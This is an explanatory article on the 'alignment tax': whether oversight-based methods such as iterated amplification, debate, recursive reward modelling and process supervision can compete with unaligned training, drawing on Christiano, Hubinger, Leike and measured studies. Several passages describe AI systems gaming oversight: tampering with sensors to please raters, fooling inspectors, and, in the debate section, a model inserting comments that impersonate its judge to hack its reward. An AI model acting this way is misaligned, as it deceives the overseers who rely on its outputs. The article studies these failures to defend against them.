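# Can oversight-based alignment methods compete with unaligned training?

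## What it means for an alignment method to be competitive

AI alignment is the work of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Several of the best-known proposals depend on oversight, in which people, usually with help from AI, judge or demonstrate behaviour and a developer trains a model on the result. Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling are all oversight-based methods. Each adds human time, computation or months of delay. The alignment tax is the performance an aligned AI system loses, or the extra money, computation or time it requires, compared with an unaligned one.

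The tax matters because developers compete. A safe method that is too expensive for any company to use will change nothing, since a rival that skips it can sell a better or cheaper product. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017), Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, made competitiveness a formal requirement. He meant that the systems a method produces should be nearly as capable and as cheap as the best that anyone could build without it. He judged methods by how much developers give up to use them, because anyone can avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead.

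### The unaligned benchmark

Alignment methods are compared here with unaligned training, which means training for whatever scores best, with no restrictions for safety. Calling it unaligned doesn't imply malice, and a system built this way might turn out to be harmless. Christiano treats such possibly unaligned systems as a benchmark for alignment researchers. The further an aligned system falls short of this benchmark, the more pressure everyone faces to give up on alignment and accept the risk.

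Christiano likes to have a particular algorithm in mind. One of his benchmarks has three components. A generative model learns to predict what the system will observe after each action, and a reward function learns to predict the scores that people give to sequences of actions and predicted observations. The third component searches for sequences that the reward function rates highly, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero searches for strong moves. Christiano thinks such a system could plausibly outcompete humans if its networks were very powerful.

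People supply the scores in this design, but human feedback alone does not make a system aligned. The raters see only what appears on the screen, so a strong enough search will find actions that make the screen look good when the actual outcome is bad, for instance by tampering with the sensors. The networks may also learn goals that match what people want on the training data but differ from it in other situations. An aligned alternative has to remove both problems and still come close to the benchmark in ability and cost.

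### Three methods and one long report

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to write long research reports, such as a three-hundred-page report on whether a coastal city should build a flood barrier. Checking each report properly would take weeks, but readers have only an afternoon. In unaligned training, the developer uses whichever signal is easiest to collect, perhaps the ratings readers give after skimming, and trains the model to increase it. If including an invented survey raises the ratings, the training reinforces inventing surveys.

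Iterated amplification relies on the fact that a person with helpers can answer harder questions than the person or a helper could alone. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines its simplest version in terms of the current model, M, and a human, H. Amp(M) is the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. To judge whether the flood report's conclusion holds up, H might ask M forty smaller questions, such as whether the damage estimate follows from the rainfall data or whether the cited survey exists, and combine the answers into a verdict. The developer then trains M to imitate the verdicts of Amp(M). This step, called distillation, produces a single model that does faster what previously required a person and forty consultations. In the next cycle, H works with the improved M and can give it larger parts of a question. With unlimited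 data, model size and training time, the process would approach a vast tree of humans consulting one another.

Distillation needs a training signal that the model cannot game. Rohin Shah's newsletter issue *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* summarises Christiano's treatment of this problem. The hope is that the overseer, a human with AI tools, is smarter than the model in training and so can catch its tricks. But the overseer may see only the finished product, not how the model made it. A model asked to draw original artwork might copy an existing picture with small changes, and the overseer may never notice. The overseer could also miss copied or fabricated passages in a flood report. Tools that expose the model's reasoning would help, but they too cost money to develop and run.

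In debate, an opponent is responsible for finding flaws. Two AI systems, often two copies of one model, argue before a judge who is weaker than either. One defends the report's conclusion and the other attacks it. The attacker might question the damage estimate in chapter four and, after the defender replies, narrow the complaint to a single table that counts the same houses twice. The judge can name a winner after reading only the exchange and that table, instead of all three hundred pages. The developer rewards the winning system and repeats the process over many questions. The method rests on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose when the debaters are well matched.

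In recursive reward modelling, a developer first trains helper models for jobs that people can judge unaided, such as checking a citation or summarising one chapter. For each job, people compare or score outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the helper against that reward model. People then use the helpers to evaluate whole flood reports, and their better-informed judgements train the reward model for the report-writing model. That model can then help people evaluate something harder, such as a city's entire coastal plan. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which set out the approach, presents the recursion as a way to extend reward modelling to domains too complex for humans to evaluate directly.

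These methods need extra compute and human time at different stages. An amplified answer to the flood question takes forty calls to the model and some of a person's day, so amplification can be efficient in use only if distillation compresses all that work into one call. Debate and recursive reward modelling need most of their extra work during training, when someone must run the second debater or the helpers and pay the judges. After training, the model can write its report alone.

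### Christiano's criterion

In his 2017 post, Christiano states the demand in an ordinary form and a strict one. The ordinary form is that a developer should be able to build a benign system as efficient and capable as the best that could be built by any means. For Christiano, this means that aligning a system should take no additional engineering for each domain of use and not much more data or computation. It also should not force developers to adopt particular techniques or bar them from others, so a method fails if it works only when everyone avoids some powerful kind of training.

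The strict form concerns growth. Christiano would count a strategy as a success if its additional costs are sublinear, so that the fraction of resources going to alignment research and to the overhead of running the system falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. Write C for the cost of the system and A(C) for the extra cost of aligning it. The condition is then

A(C)/C → 0 as C grows.

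A(C) can grow without limit as long as it grows more slowly than C. The table shows three hypothetical methods at three system sizes. The first costs a fixed $50 million, the second starts at $50 million and doubles whenever C grows tenfold, and the third adds 20% at every size.

| Cost of the system | Fixed $50 million | Doubles with each tenfold growth | Flat 20% surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | 50% | 20% |
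| $1 billion | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |

The flat surcharge fails the strict test no matter how small it is, and the other two methods pass. But at $100 million, the flat surcharge is by far the cheapest of the three. The strict test concerns a method's long-term trend, so a developer setting this year's budget could reasonably choose a method that fails it.

Christiano also wants methods to be secure, so that they hold up even in the worst circumstances, and scalable, so that they keep working as the underlying learning improves. Scalability affects cost because researchers must keep repairing a method that breaks with each new generation of models, and developers must repeatedly choose between paying for the repairs and pressing ahead without them. Christiano would accept modest repairs, but thinks it is easy to underestimate in advance how much repair will be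 needed.

He gives two reasons for insisting on competitiveness. The first is that it is fairly easy to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive method will be. If a proposal forbids some technique, anyone can see that it may fall behind, but nobody can say whether by 5% or by a factor of fifty, because that depends on how useful the technique turns out to be. A researcher who accepts "a bit uncompetitive" therefore doesn't know how large the gap will be, and is likely to underestimate it.

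The other reason is that if a single developer adopts an uncompetitive method alone, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the most risk. Preventing this takes coordination. Christiano calls doing this through domestic regulation "a huge headache" and expects international agreement to be harder still, since a cautious country would risk being overtaken by a less cautious one. He does think society will accept some loss of efficiency for alignment, but coordination gets harder as that loss grows.

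These reasons support different standards. Every reduction in the tax makes coordination easier, so the coordination argument favours a low tax but not specifically a zero tax. The reason to hold research to the strict form is that a shortfall is difficult to estimate.

Christiano conceded that his demands may be impossible to meet but defended aiming at them anyway. He saw no fundamental obstruction and thought it very hard to say in advance what is possible. If an obstruction does exist, he argued, understanding it would help researchers choose better targets and help institutions prepare for imperfect alignment. A commenter on the post's 2019 republication objected that the demands look very difficult and do not seem strictly necessary for a good outcome. The commenter added that even if the demands are impossible, researchers may never find that out. They could work for years on provably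 robust systems without succeeding or finding a clear obstruction. Most of that work would be useless if the systems people actually build turned out robust enough to avoid catastrophe.

Christiano's defence in the original post does not fully answer this objection. Researchers can learn from an obstruction only if they recognise it, and the commenter doubted that conceptual research usually enables them to, while granting that it sometimes has. The objection is weaker against the demand for a low alignment tax than against the demand for robustness, which was the commenter's own example. Researchers who aim for a vanishing tax and get stuck at 15% have still made the method easier to adopt and the coordination problem smaller.

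### Kinds of cost

A single ratio hides differences that matter to a developer. Hubinger divides competitiveness in two. A method is training competitive if a team, or a group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use the training procedure without losing all of that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI for. The first definition is looser than Christiano's criterion because it lets a leading team give up part of its lead. For example, a developer six months ahead could accept a method that takes four months longer. Hubinger also notes that doing nothing is safe in itself but still unacceptable, because it does not improve on what would have happened anyway.

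*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates performance, cost and date competitiveness. These measure how well a system does the relevant tasks, how cheaply it can be built and operated, and how soon developers can create it, each compared with its rivals. Their relative importance depends on how AI develops. If the first system past some threshold improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but 100 days late, loses. If AI agents take over the economy gradually across decades, cost and performance are decisive and the date hardly matters. In Kokotajlo's third scenario, factions are in a long struggle that they win by strategy, so the quality of an AI adviser matters far more than its price.

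Jan Leike, who worked on aligning OpenAI's language models, independently arrived at a similar division in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is any performance lost through alignment, relative to an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and pay for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model (one trained only to predict text) into a sufficiently aligned one.

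| What the developer gives up | Hubinger | Kokotajlo | Leike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished system | Performance competitiveness | Performance | Performance tax |
| Money and computation to build it | Training competitiveness | Cost | Development tax |
| Time | Training competitiveness | Date | Time-to-deployment tax |
| Money and computation to run it | No separate category | Cost | Performance tax, once converted into computation |

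The schemes match least well in the last row, which matters a good deal for oversight. A commenter on *Three Kinds of Competitiveness* argued that a developer can bear a high building cost more easily than a high running cost, such as that of methods that still need human feedback long after deployment. Leike's development taxes are easier for the developer to bear. He writes that most of that cost does not depend on the size of the model, like the fixed $50 million above, though he adds that in practice companies justify larger alignment teams for larger models.

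Another participant in the discussion, whom others call Paul and who is very likely Christiano, preferred to combine performance and cost into one measure, "competitive with X% overhead", since a developer can usually trade one for the other. A comment in the thread gives the goal for iterated amplification as about 10% overhead, but leaves open whether this is achievable. Kokotajlo replied that the exchange rate between performance and cost varies too much for one number. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in a gradual economic takeover, or to a hundredth in a struggle between factions.

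Leike proposes a way to measure the alignment tax on a given capability. Suppose the unaligned model scores Z and the aligned model scores less. If the aligned model must use T% more computation when it answers to reach Z, the alignment tax on that capability is T%. It could use the extra computation to sample several answers and keep the best. A model that must always sample two answers where the unaligned model needs one uses twice the computation, so its tax is 100%.

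For a model that needs several samples only on some tasks, the same rule gives

T = p × (n − 1) × 100%,

where n is the number of samples and p the share of tasks that need them. Sampling four answers on a tenth of tasks means three extra samples on that tenth, a tax of 30%. Leike's post gives 40% for this case, because it multiplies the tenth by all four samples and so counts as extra the one that the unaligned model would have needed too.

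This conversion leaves out the effort of picking the best answer. It also fails when more sampling can't recover the lost performance. If a model refuses a legitimate request every time, for example, no finite T describes the tax. Where the conversion does work, the performance tax can be judged by Christiano's strict test. A developer who must sample twice for every answer pays double at any scale, so this tax fails the test unless the need for extra samples shrinks as models improve.

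## Whether amplification and recursive reward modelling could match unaligned training

In a 2018 post, Christiano named three conditions under which iterated amplification could match the unaligned benchmark. Models that learn through amplification must predict as well as models that learn directly from data. Training a model against its worst-case behaviour must not hurt its average performance. Amplification must add little overhead. Much the same conditions apply to recursive reward modelling, which Hubinger treats as a form of amplification whose distillation step uses a learned reward instead of imitation.

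### Dividing hard problems into small ones

Direct training can teach a model any pattern that improves its predictions, including patterns nobody can explain. Amplification has to match those predictions by splitting questions into parts. If some kinds of thinking cannot be split up, amplified models will be worse at them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pressed this point in 2018. He asked Christiano to imagine copies of a clever agent that each run for one day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and able to understand algebra by the evening. He then asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization. As Yudkowsky understood it, Christiano's design set the one-day limit because a developer can collect many examples of people thinking for a day but few of people thinking for a month.

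Hessian-free optimization trains neural networks using the curvature of the error as well as its slope. For a network with n parameters, the curvature is described by an n × n table of second derivatives called the Hessian, so a network with a million parameters would need a trillion entries. The method computes only the table's product with one direction at a time, without building the table itself. Each product takes about as much computation as finding the slope a few times.

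Yudkowsky chose this example because no everyday metaphor conveys it well enough for engineering. He could imagine the agents producing it only by following instructions they did not understand, like the man in John Searle's thought experiment who answers questions in Chinese by applying rules to symbols he cannot read. Such a system might be capable, but the agents' good intentions would not carry over to it, because none of them could tell what the system as a whole was doing.

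Christiano replied that the obvious way to settle the matter was to run the experiment, but with simpler tasks, since inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He saw the dispute as one "about the decomposability of cognitive work". He also denied assuming that good parts make a good whole. He planned to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, then combine them in ways that add ability without introducing harmful optimization.

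In a related discussion, another critic asked how amplification could reproduce creative insight. Solutions sometimes occur to people after months of thought, and they can't observe the process that produced them, let alone divide it into parts. Christiano answered that if reinforcement learning can become creative by trial and error, amplification can run the same search. Finding a particular string of twenty binary digits means searching about a million candidates. A system could begin with ten-digit problems, which have 1,024 candidates, and distil what it learns about unpromising beginnings into a model that skips them in longer searches. AlphaZero improves in a similar way. Christiano conceded that the difficult part is searching this way without introducing the harmful optimization that amplification is meant to avoid. His answer therefore moves much of the problem from the first condition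 to the second.

Ought, a research organisation, ran some early experiments on decomposition with human participants. Goldhaber and Evans describe one from late 2018 in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. Volunteer programmers took turns at puzzles that require mathematical insight and working code. Each had ten minutes before passing the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four.

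The low success rate partly reflects a shortage of turns. Forty-eight hours allowed 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem, and one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. But longer chains also had trouble. The longest involved 41 people and failed, probably because of one faulty line of code that nobody could find in a ten-minute turn. One participant recalled spending whole turns reading ten pages of notes, and making the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber, who led the project, drew no firm conclusion about decomposition because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the result.

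In the next experiment, reported in *Evaluating arguments one step at a time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert defended the claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

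Without any argument to read, the judges did no better than chance. With two-level trees, the procedure classified 34 of 49 claims correctly. It accepted only one false claim, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and another setting it tried lowered accuracy from 69% to 55%. Some errors arose because the relevant information was spread too widely for a single step. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", and the signs that they were adults were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could refute the claim.

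These results are weak evidence against decomposition because the trees were tiny and the participants had little practice. Ought also tended to choose tests whose success would support an argument for safety, even if their failure would reveal little.

At OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used models as the helpers in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. They cut novels into passages short enough for GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people wrote or compared summaries after reading only the text the model had been given, and the researchers trained the model on those summaries and comparisons. Asking people to read whole books would have cost more than fifty times as much per piece of training data.

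For the final test, two people read each of forty popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, a score that some human-written summaries also received, but the model's average was still well below human level. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the individual steps because errors accumulated from step to step. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand in a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal.

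The study's results can also be roughly compared with those of other researchers, who had trained an 11-billion-parameter model directly on a collection of books with reference summaries. OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model did about as well as theirs on word overlap with the references and better on similarity of meaning. The models differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of decomposition, but the comparison gives no sign that it greatly reduced performance. Current models can read a whole novel at once, so summarizing one no longer requires decomposition.

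Teams of AI agents now split much larger jobs among themselves. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days in 2026 to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By Anthropic's count, the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day.

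The first attempts had failed because, as in the relay experiment, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. Its central idea is a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs (DAPLab, 2026). An agent could pick an unproved statement and work on it separately, much like the relay player who only had to write a test for primes.

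This is strong evidence that agents with limited memory can together produce something too large for any one of them to take in at once, but it answers only part of Yudkowsky's challenge. The agents started out knowing far more than algebra and followed a published proof, so mathematicians had already done much of the work of dividing up the problem. Lean also rejected proofs with faulty steps, so mistakes could not build up as they did in the book summaries. No such checker exists for a report on flood barriers. Since Lean accepts a valid proof whatever the motives of its author, the project provides little evidence about alignment. The team's work also wasn't distilled into a single model, which is the subject of Christiano's first condition.

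### Training for X and only X

The second condition concerns how much extra work it takes to rule out rare but disastrous behaviour. Yudkowsky gave the example of a model that writes programs for solving Rubik's Cubes. A developer can easily run a program, confirm that it solves cubes and reward the model. It is much harder to confirm that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. An aligned project has to solve this harder problem too, while an unaligned project can train on the easy test alone. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that difficulties of this kind would together add two years of development.

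Perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because the model would do only what the person does. But Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats a historical master than one whose moves a scholar could not tell from the master's. A system capable of exact imitation would therefore probably arrive after the first dangerous systems, so relying on this approach would mean a delay.

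Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible. He relied instead on a smarter overseer examining how a weaker model reached its answer, and on developers looking for situations in which the model might behave badly, or for proof that it would not. He considered both hard, and wrote that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

Such checks can slow training. Hubinger warns that a model inspected only at intervals may never become transparent enough to pass. A developer can instead train the model to pass. This makes success more likely, but it may require much more oversight and could produce a model that satisfies the inspector without being safe.

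A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, expected amplification to perform far worse with safe distillation than with the most capable unrestricted supervised learning available at the time. The commenter supposed that OpenAI could build a general AI agent in some number of years on a budget of $10 million a year. Building an aligned agent using amplification would then take at most twice as long with 5% probability, at most ten times as long with 30%, and at most a hundred times as long with 60%, by the commenter's estimate. The remaining 40% was for an even longer delay. Christiano had been far more hopeful in 2017, when he put the chance that his basic strategy could eventually train benign versions of leading reinforcement-learning agents at "perhaps as high as 50%".

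The substitution argument supports the direction of the commenter's estimate but not its size. Removing a restriction cannot make the best achievable system worse, so the alignment tax is at least zero. Christiano had said it was very hard to tell how far above zero it is, and the commenter knew of no strong evidence either way. Yudkowsky's estimate of two extra years implies a much smaller delay than the commenter's. A ten-year project would take 1.2 times as long, and the commenter gave only a 3% chance to a delay that short. However, the two estimates are not of quite the same thing, because Yudkowsky meant the added work of alignment in general and doubted that amplification would succeed at all.

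### How much overhead is too much

Without distillation, the number of answers amplification requires grows exponentially with the number of levels. If a person splits a question into forty subquestions and every helper does the same, three levels require 40³ = 64,000 answers at the bottom. Distillation after each cycle keeps the number at forty.

Forty calls could still be too many if every training example needed them. Training a model on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it once. Suppose an amplified answer takes b such runs, and the developer needs one for a share s of the training examples. The overhead, as a fraction of ordinary training, is then about

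s × b / 3.

With b = 40, training would take about 14 times as much compute if every example used an amplified answer. If only one example in a hundred did, training would take 13% more compute, close to the 10% overhead mentioned earlier as a goal for the method. These figures exclude human time, but Hubinger notes that the model can play the human's part in some cases, for instance when it is confident.

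Overhead also depends on the structure of the task. In the book experiment, each summary was usually five to ten times shorter than its source, so all the higher levels of summarising together added at most about 25% to the text the model had to read, excluding earlier summaries included for context. Wu and colleagues did not distil the procedure into a single model. They expected distillation to save little computation, since most of the computation went into reading the original passages.

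Making distillation trustworthy could require far more computation and human time. Yudkowsky described a scheme, which he attributed to Christiano, in which a developer trains a million varied predictors of human behaviour in the hope that at least one is honest. Where their predictions differ, the developer asks a real person and discards the predictors that were wrong. Running a million predictors to get the work of one multiplies the computation by a million. Yudkowsky also estimated, with some doubt, that removing a single bad predictor might take 14 million checks, each requiring a person to think for a day, or about 38,000 years of human thought in total. Christiano guessed that a small, fixed number of checks per bad predictor would be enough.

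Christiano replied that he had offered the predictors as one possible approach, and had since become more optimistic about verifying models and making them transparent. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal. Yudkowsky could accept a slowdown of around 20 to 1 if the scheme met his other requirements, whereas Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown (an alignment tax of 900%) was "almost totally doomed". By his own standard, Christiano's proposal would therefore fail at a much smaller slowdown than the one Yudkowsky feared.

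### What Hubinger's assessments depend on

In 2020, Hubinger assessed amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate for both training and performance competitiveness. He gave no scores, and each assessment depends on questions that were unanswered at the time.

| Method | Training is competitive if | The finished system is competitive if |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Imitation teaches efficiently and models can pass the safety checks | People can always break hard tasks into easier ones |
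| Recursive reward modelling | Learned rewards can efficiently train one model for many poorly defined tasks | The chain of people and models finds good ideas without its members competing for control |
| Debate | Models learn efficiently from debates despite the limited supply of human judgements | Theoretical results for ideal debaters carry over to real ones |

Hubinger expects imitation of human language to be efficient enough for work such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Amplification could therefore be competitive to train if the main economic uses of advanced AI are like general decision-making. But if a tree of people cannot reproduce flashes of insight, the finished system would still fall short on problems that require them. One variant trains the model to win the approval of the person with helpers instead of imitating their answers. It might do better,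 because people often recognise good ideas that they could not have produced. But people also approve of bad ideas that sound convincing, and if the flaws take years to appear, the variant will look more competitive than it is.

Recursive reward modelling also needs only feedback from people, which is usually easier to provide than demonstrations. It can reward long-term strategies that a person judging one step at a time would miss. But if the models in the chain are optimising for different final results, they may work against one another and make the system less useful and less safe.

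Debate resembles the self-play that produced strong programs for Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. Those games have automatic scoring, while debate needs a human judge, so developers can collect much less training data. A model that predicts the judges' verdicts could fill the gap, though debaters might learn to exploit its mistakes.

The theoretical case for debate's performance is stronger than the case for recursive reward modelling or approval-based amplification. If debaters can cross-examine each other, arbitrarily strong ones can convince a judge with limited computing time of the correct answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check. The comparable result for the other two methods covers only NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. But no real model is arbitrarily strong, and Hubinger thinks the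 difference may be very small in practice.

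## Measured costs of human feedback, step-by-step supervision and debate

Since 2020, researchers have measured the costs of several oversight-based methods, but rarely against the baseline Christiano had in mind. The earliest figures are for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is effectively the first stage of recursive reward modelling, in which people judge outputs without AI help.

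### Human feedback

OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text, into InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this training lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team recovered most of the loss by mixing in more training on GPT-3's original text-prediction data. The resulting model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, but still scored lower on translation and two reading tests.

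Training on human feedback improved GPT-3's responses to real requests from OpenAI's customers, according to human raters. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Raters who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

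The development tax was modest. The two main training runs for the largest InstructGPT used about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Leike roughly guesses in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the full cost, including staff and human labellers, was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. The work delayed deployment by about nine months. OpenAI later cut the delay to three months by reusing data and code, but Leike warns that such savings will not last if more capable models need new alignment techniques.

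The loss in performance also depended on model size. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested a very light intervention, a 4,600-word prompt containing sample conversations with a helpful, polite assistant. The prompt lowered small models' scores on two programming tests but raised the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size.

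Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern with full RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. RLHF lowered small models' average scores on seven benchmarks. It raised the two largest models' scores when the prompt included no examples and left them unchanged when it included some. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models that Anthropic had already specialised in code.

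Christiano's strict test requires an alignment tax that shrinks as models grow, but these studies used a weaker baseline than his, comparing RLHF with models that only predict text rather than with unaligned training. Unaligned training can itself be a simple form of RLHF, as when a developer rewards flood reports based on hurried readers' ratings. The results show that learning from human preferences makes models more useful with a modest tax. They provide little evidence about the tax from replacing hurried readers with careful ones who have AI help, and Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive alignment methods might carry a tax.

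### Rewarding steps or results

A more careful overseer can judge how a model reached its answer. Process supervision rewards each step of the reasoning, while outcome supervision rewards only the final result. In 2022, Ought argued that process supervision could be safer and competitive. A model rewarded only for results may find strategies that people cannot understand. In work such as long-range forecasting, developers can't wait for the results, so outcome supervision has no advantage there.

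In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on the final answer alone. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems and measured how often its final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step. Each version of the model wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model.

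| Training | How the system chose its answer | Wrong final answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
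| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from outcome-trained reward model | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning from step-trained reward model | The same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Rewarding right answers required five worked examples, compared with about 7,100 for imitation, and lost little accuracy. But it left far more hidden mistakes. The size of that difference is uncertain because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to object and 22.8% if one objection were enough.

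The last two rows differ little. Reward models trained only on outcomes agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the outcomes themselves. Uesato and colleagues thought this might be specific to their dataset.

Process supervision had a clearer advantage in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), which used harder problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels chose among many solutions from a separate model and picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes.

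The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions. In a smaller experiment with identical sets, process supervision still did better at every amount of data. Process supervision therefore had a negative performance tax, but its development tax included hundreds of thousands of human judgements. Outcome labels required almost no human work because a computer could check the answers. Lightman and colleagues expect this difference to disappear in more complex fields, where a person must look for a solution's first mistake to confirm that it is right. They used neither reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model could not learn to exploit them.

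Leading developers have since relied heavily on rewarding outcomes. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it had trained largely by rewarding correct final answers. A program can check such answers, which leaves a model little to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that step-by-step reward models bring back the risk of exploitation because they are themselves learned. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites tests in which such reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in the two datasets that the DeepMind and OpenAI studies used.

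Other researchers are combining the two signals or looking for better step labels. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds credit for the eventual answer to each step's score. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses formal proofs in Lean to train a model that checks ordinary written proofs. When a proof contains an error, the checker's reward is the share of correct steps it approves multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it rejects, so the reward is zero if it approves every step or rejects every step.

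None of this work shows which kind of supervision would produce the better leading model. Outcome training is inexpensive and hard to outperform when a program can check the result. The case for process supervision is stronger for tasks like the flood report, where no such program exists.

### How little a debate judge needs to check

Debate promises to keep the judge's work small however long the disputed reasoning is. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe one such protocol, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. One debater works through a long computation that includes human judgements, and states at each step how likely the next result is to be a yes. The other debater can stop the debate and challenge a single step. The judge then checks only that step, by sampling it r times, where

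r = 192 × d² × log 100, and d is about 150 × K.

K measures how far small errors in individual judgements can shift the final answer. The formula does not include the length of the computation, so if K stays the same, the judge does no more work for a million steps than for a thousand, and the judging required could pass Christiano's strict test. But when K is 1, r is in the tens of millions, far more judgements than people could supply. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small, so the result is better evidence about how the number of judgements grows than about how many a debate would need today.

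### Debate and reward hacking

When no program can check an answer, developers can have an AI model judge it. The model in training may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is an example of reward hacking. Unaligned training then wastes computation on fooling the judge, and the ability the developer wanted may stagnate or decline. The alignment tax can therefore be negative, because a method that keeps the judge accurate can produce a better system even if it costs more to run.

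Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found such a benefit in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026; RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the problem and the model's solution. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, and the judge read its objections before deciding. The more the judge favoured the critic, the less reward the solution earned. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

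The baseline model soon learned to hack the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline, and stayed near its peak. This stability matters because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

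The researchers also trained a model directly on the correct answers, and it scored 77.3%. Debate therefore scored about two points higher than an AI judge alone, a negative performance tax, and about two and a half points lower than training on correct answers, a positive tax. The first comparison is the relevant one for tasks that no program can check.

Debate also made training slower. The team cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. Kenton and colleagues discuss both effects but don't give a total for the added computation. Training the baseline for longer would not have helped, since its accuracy was already falling, but a developer could have used the same computation for a stronger judge.

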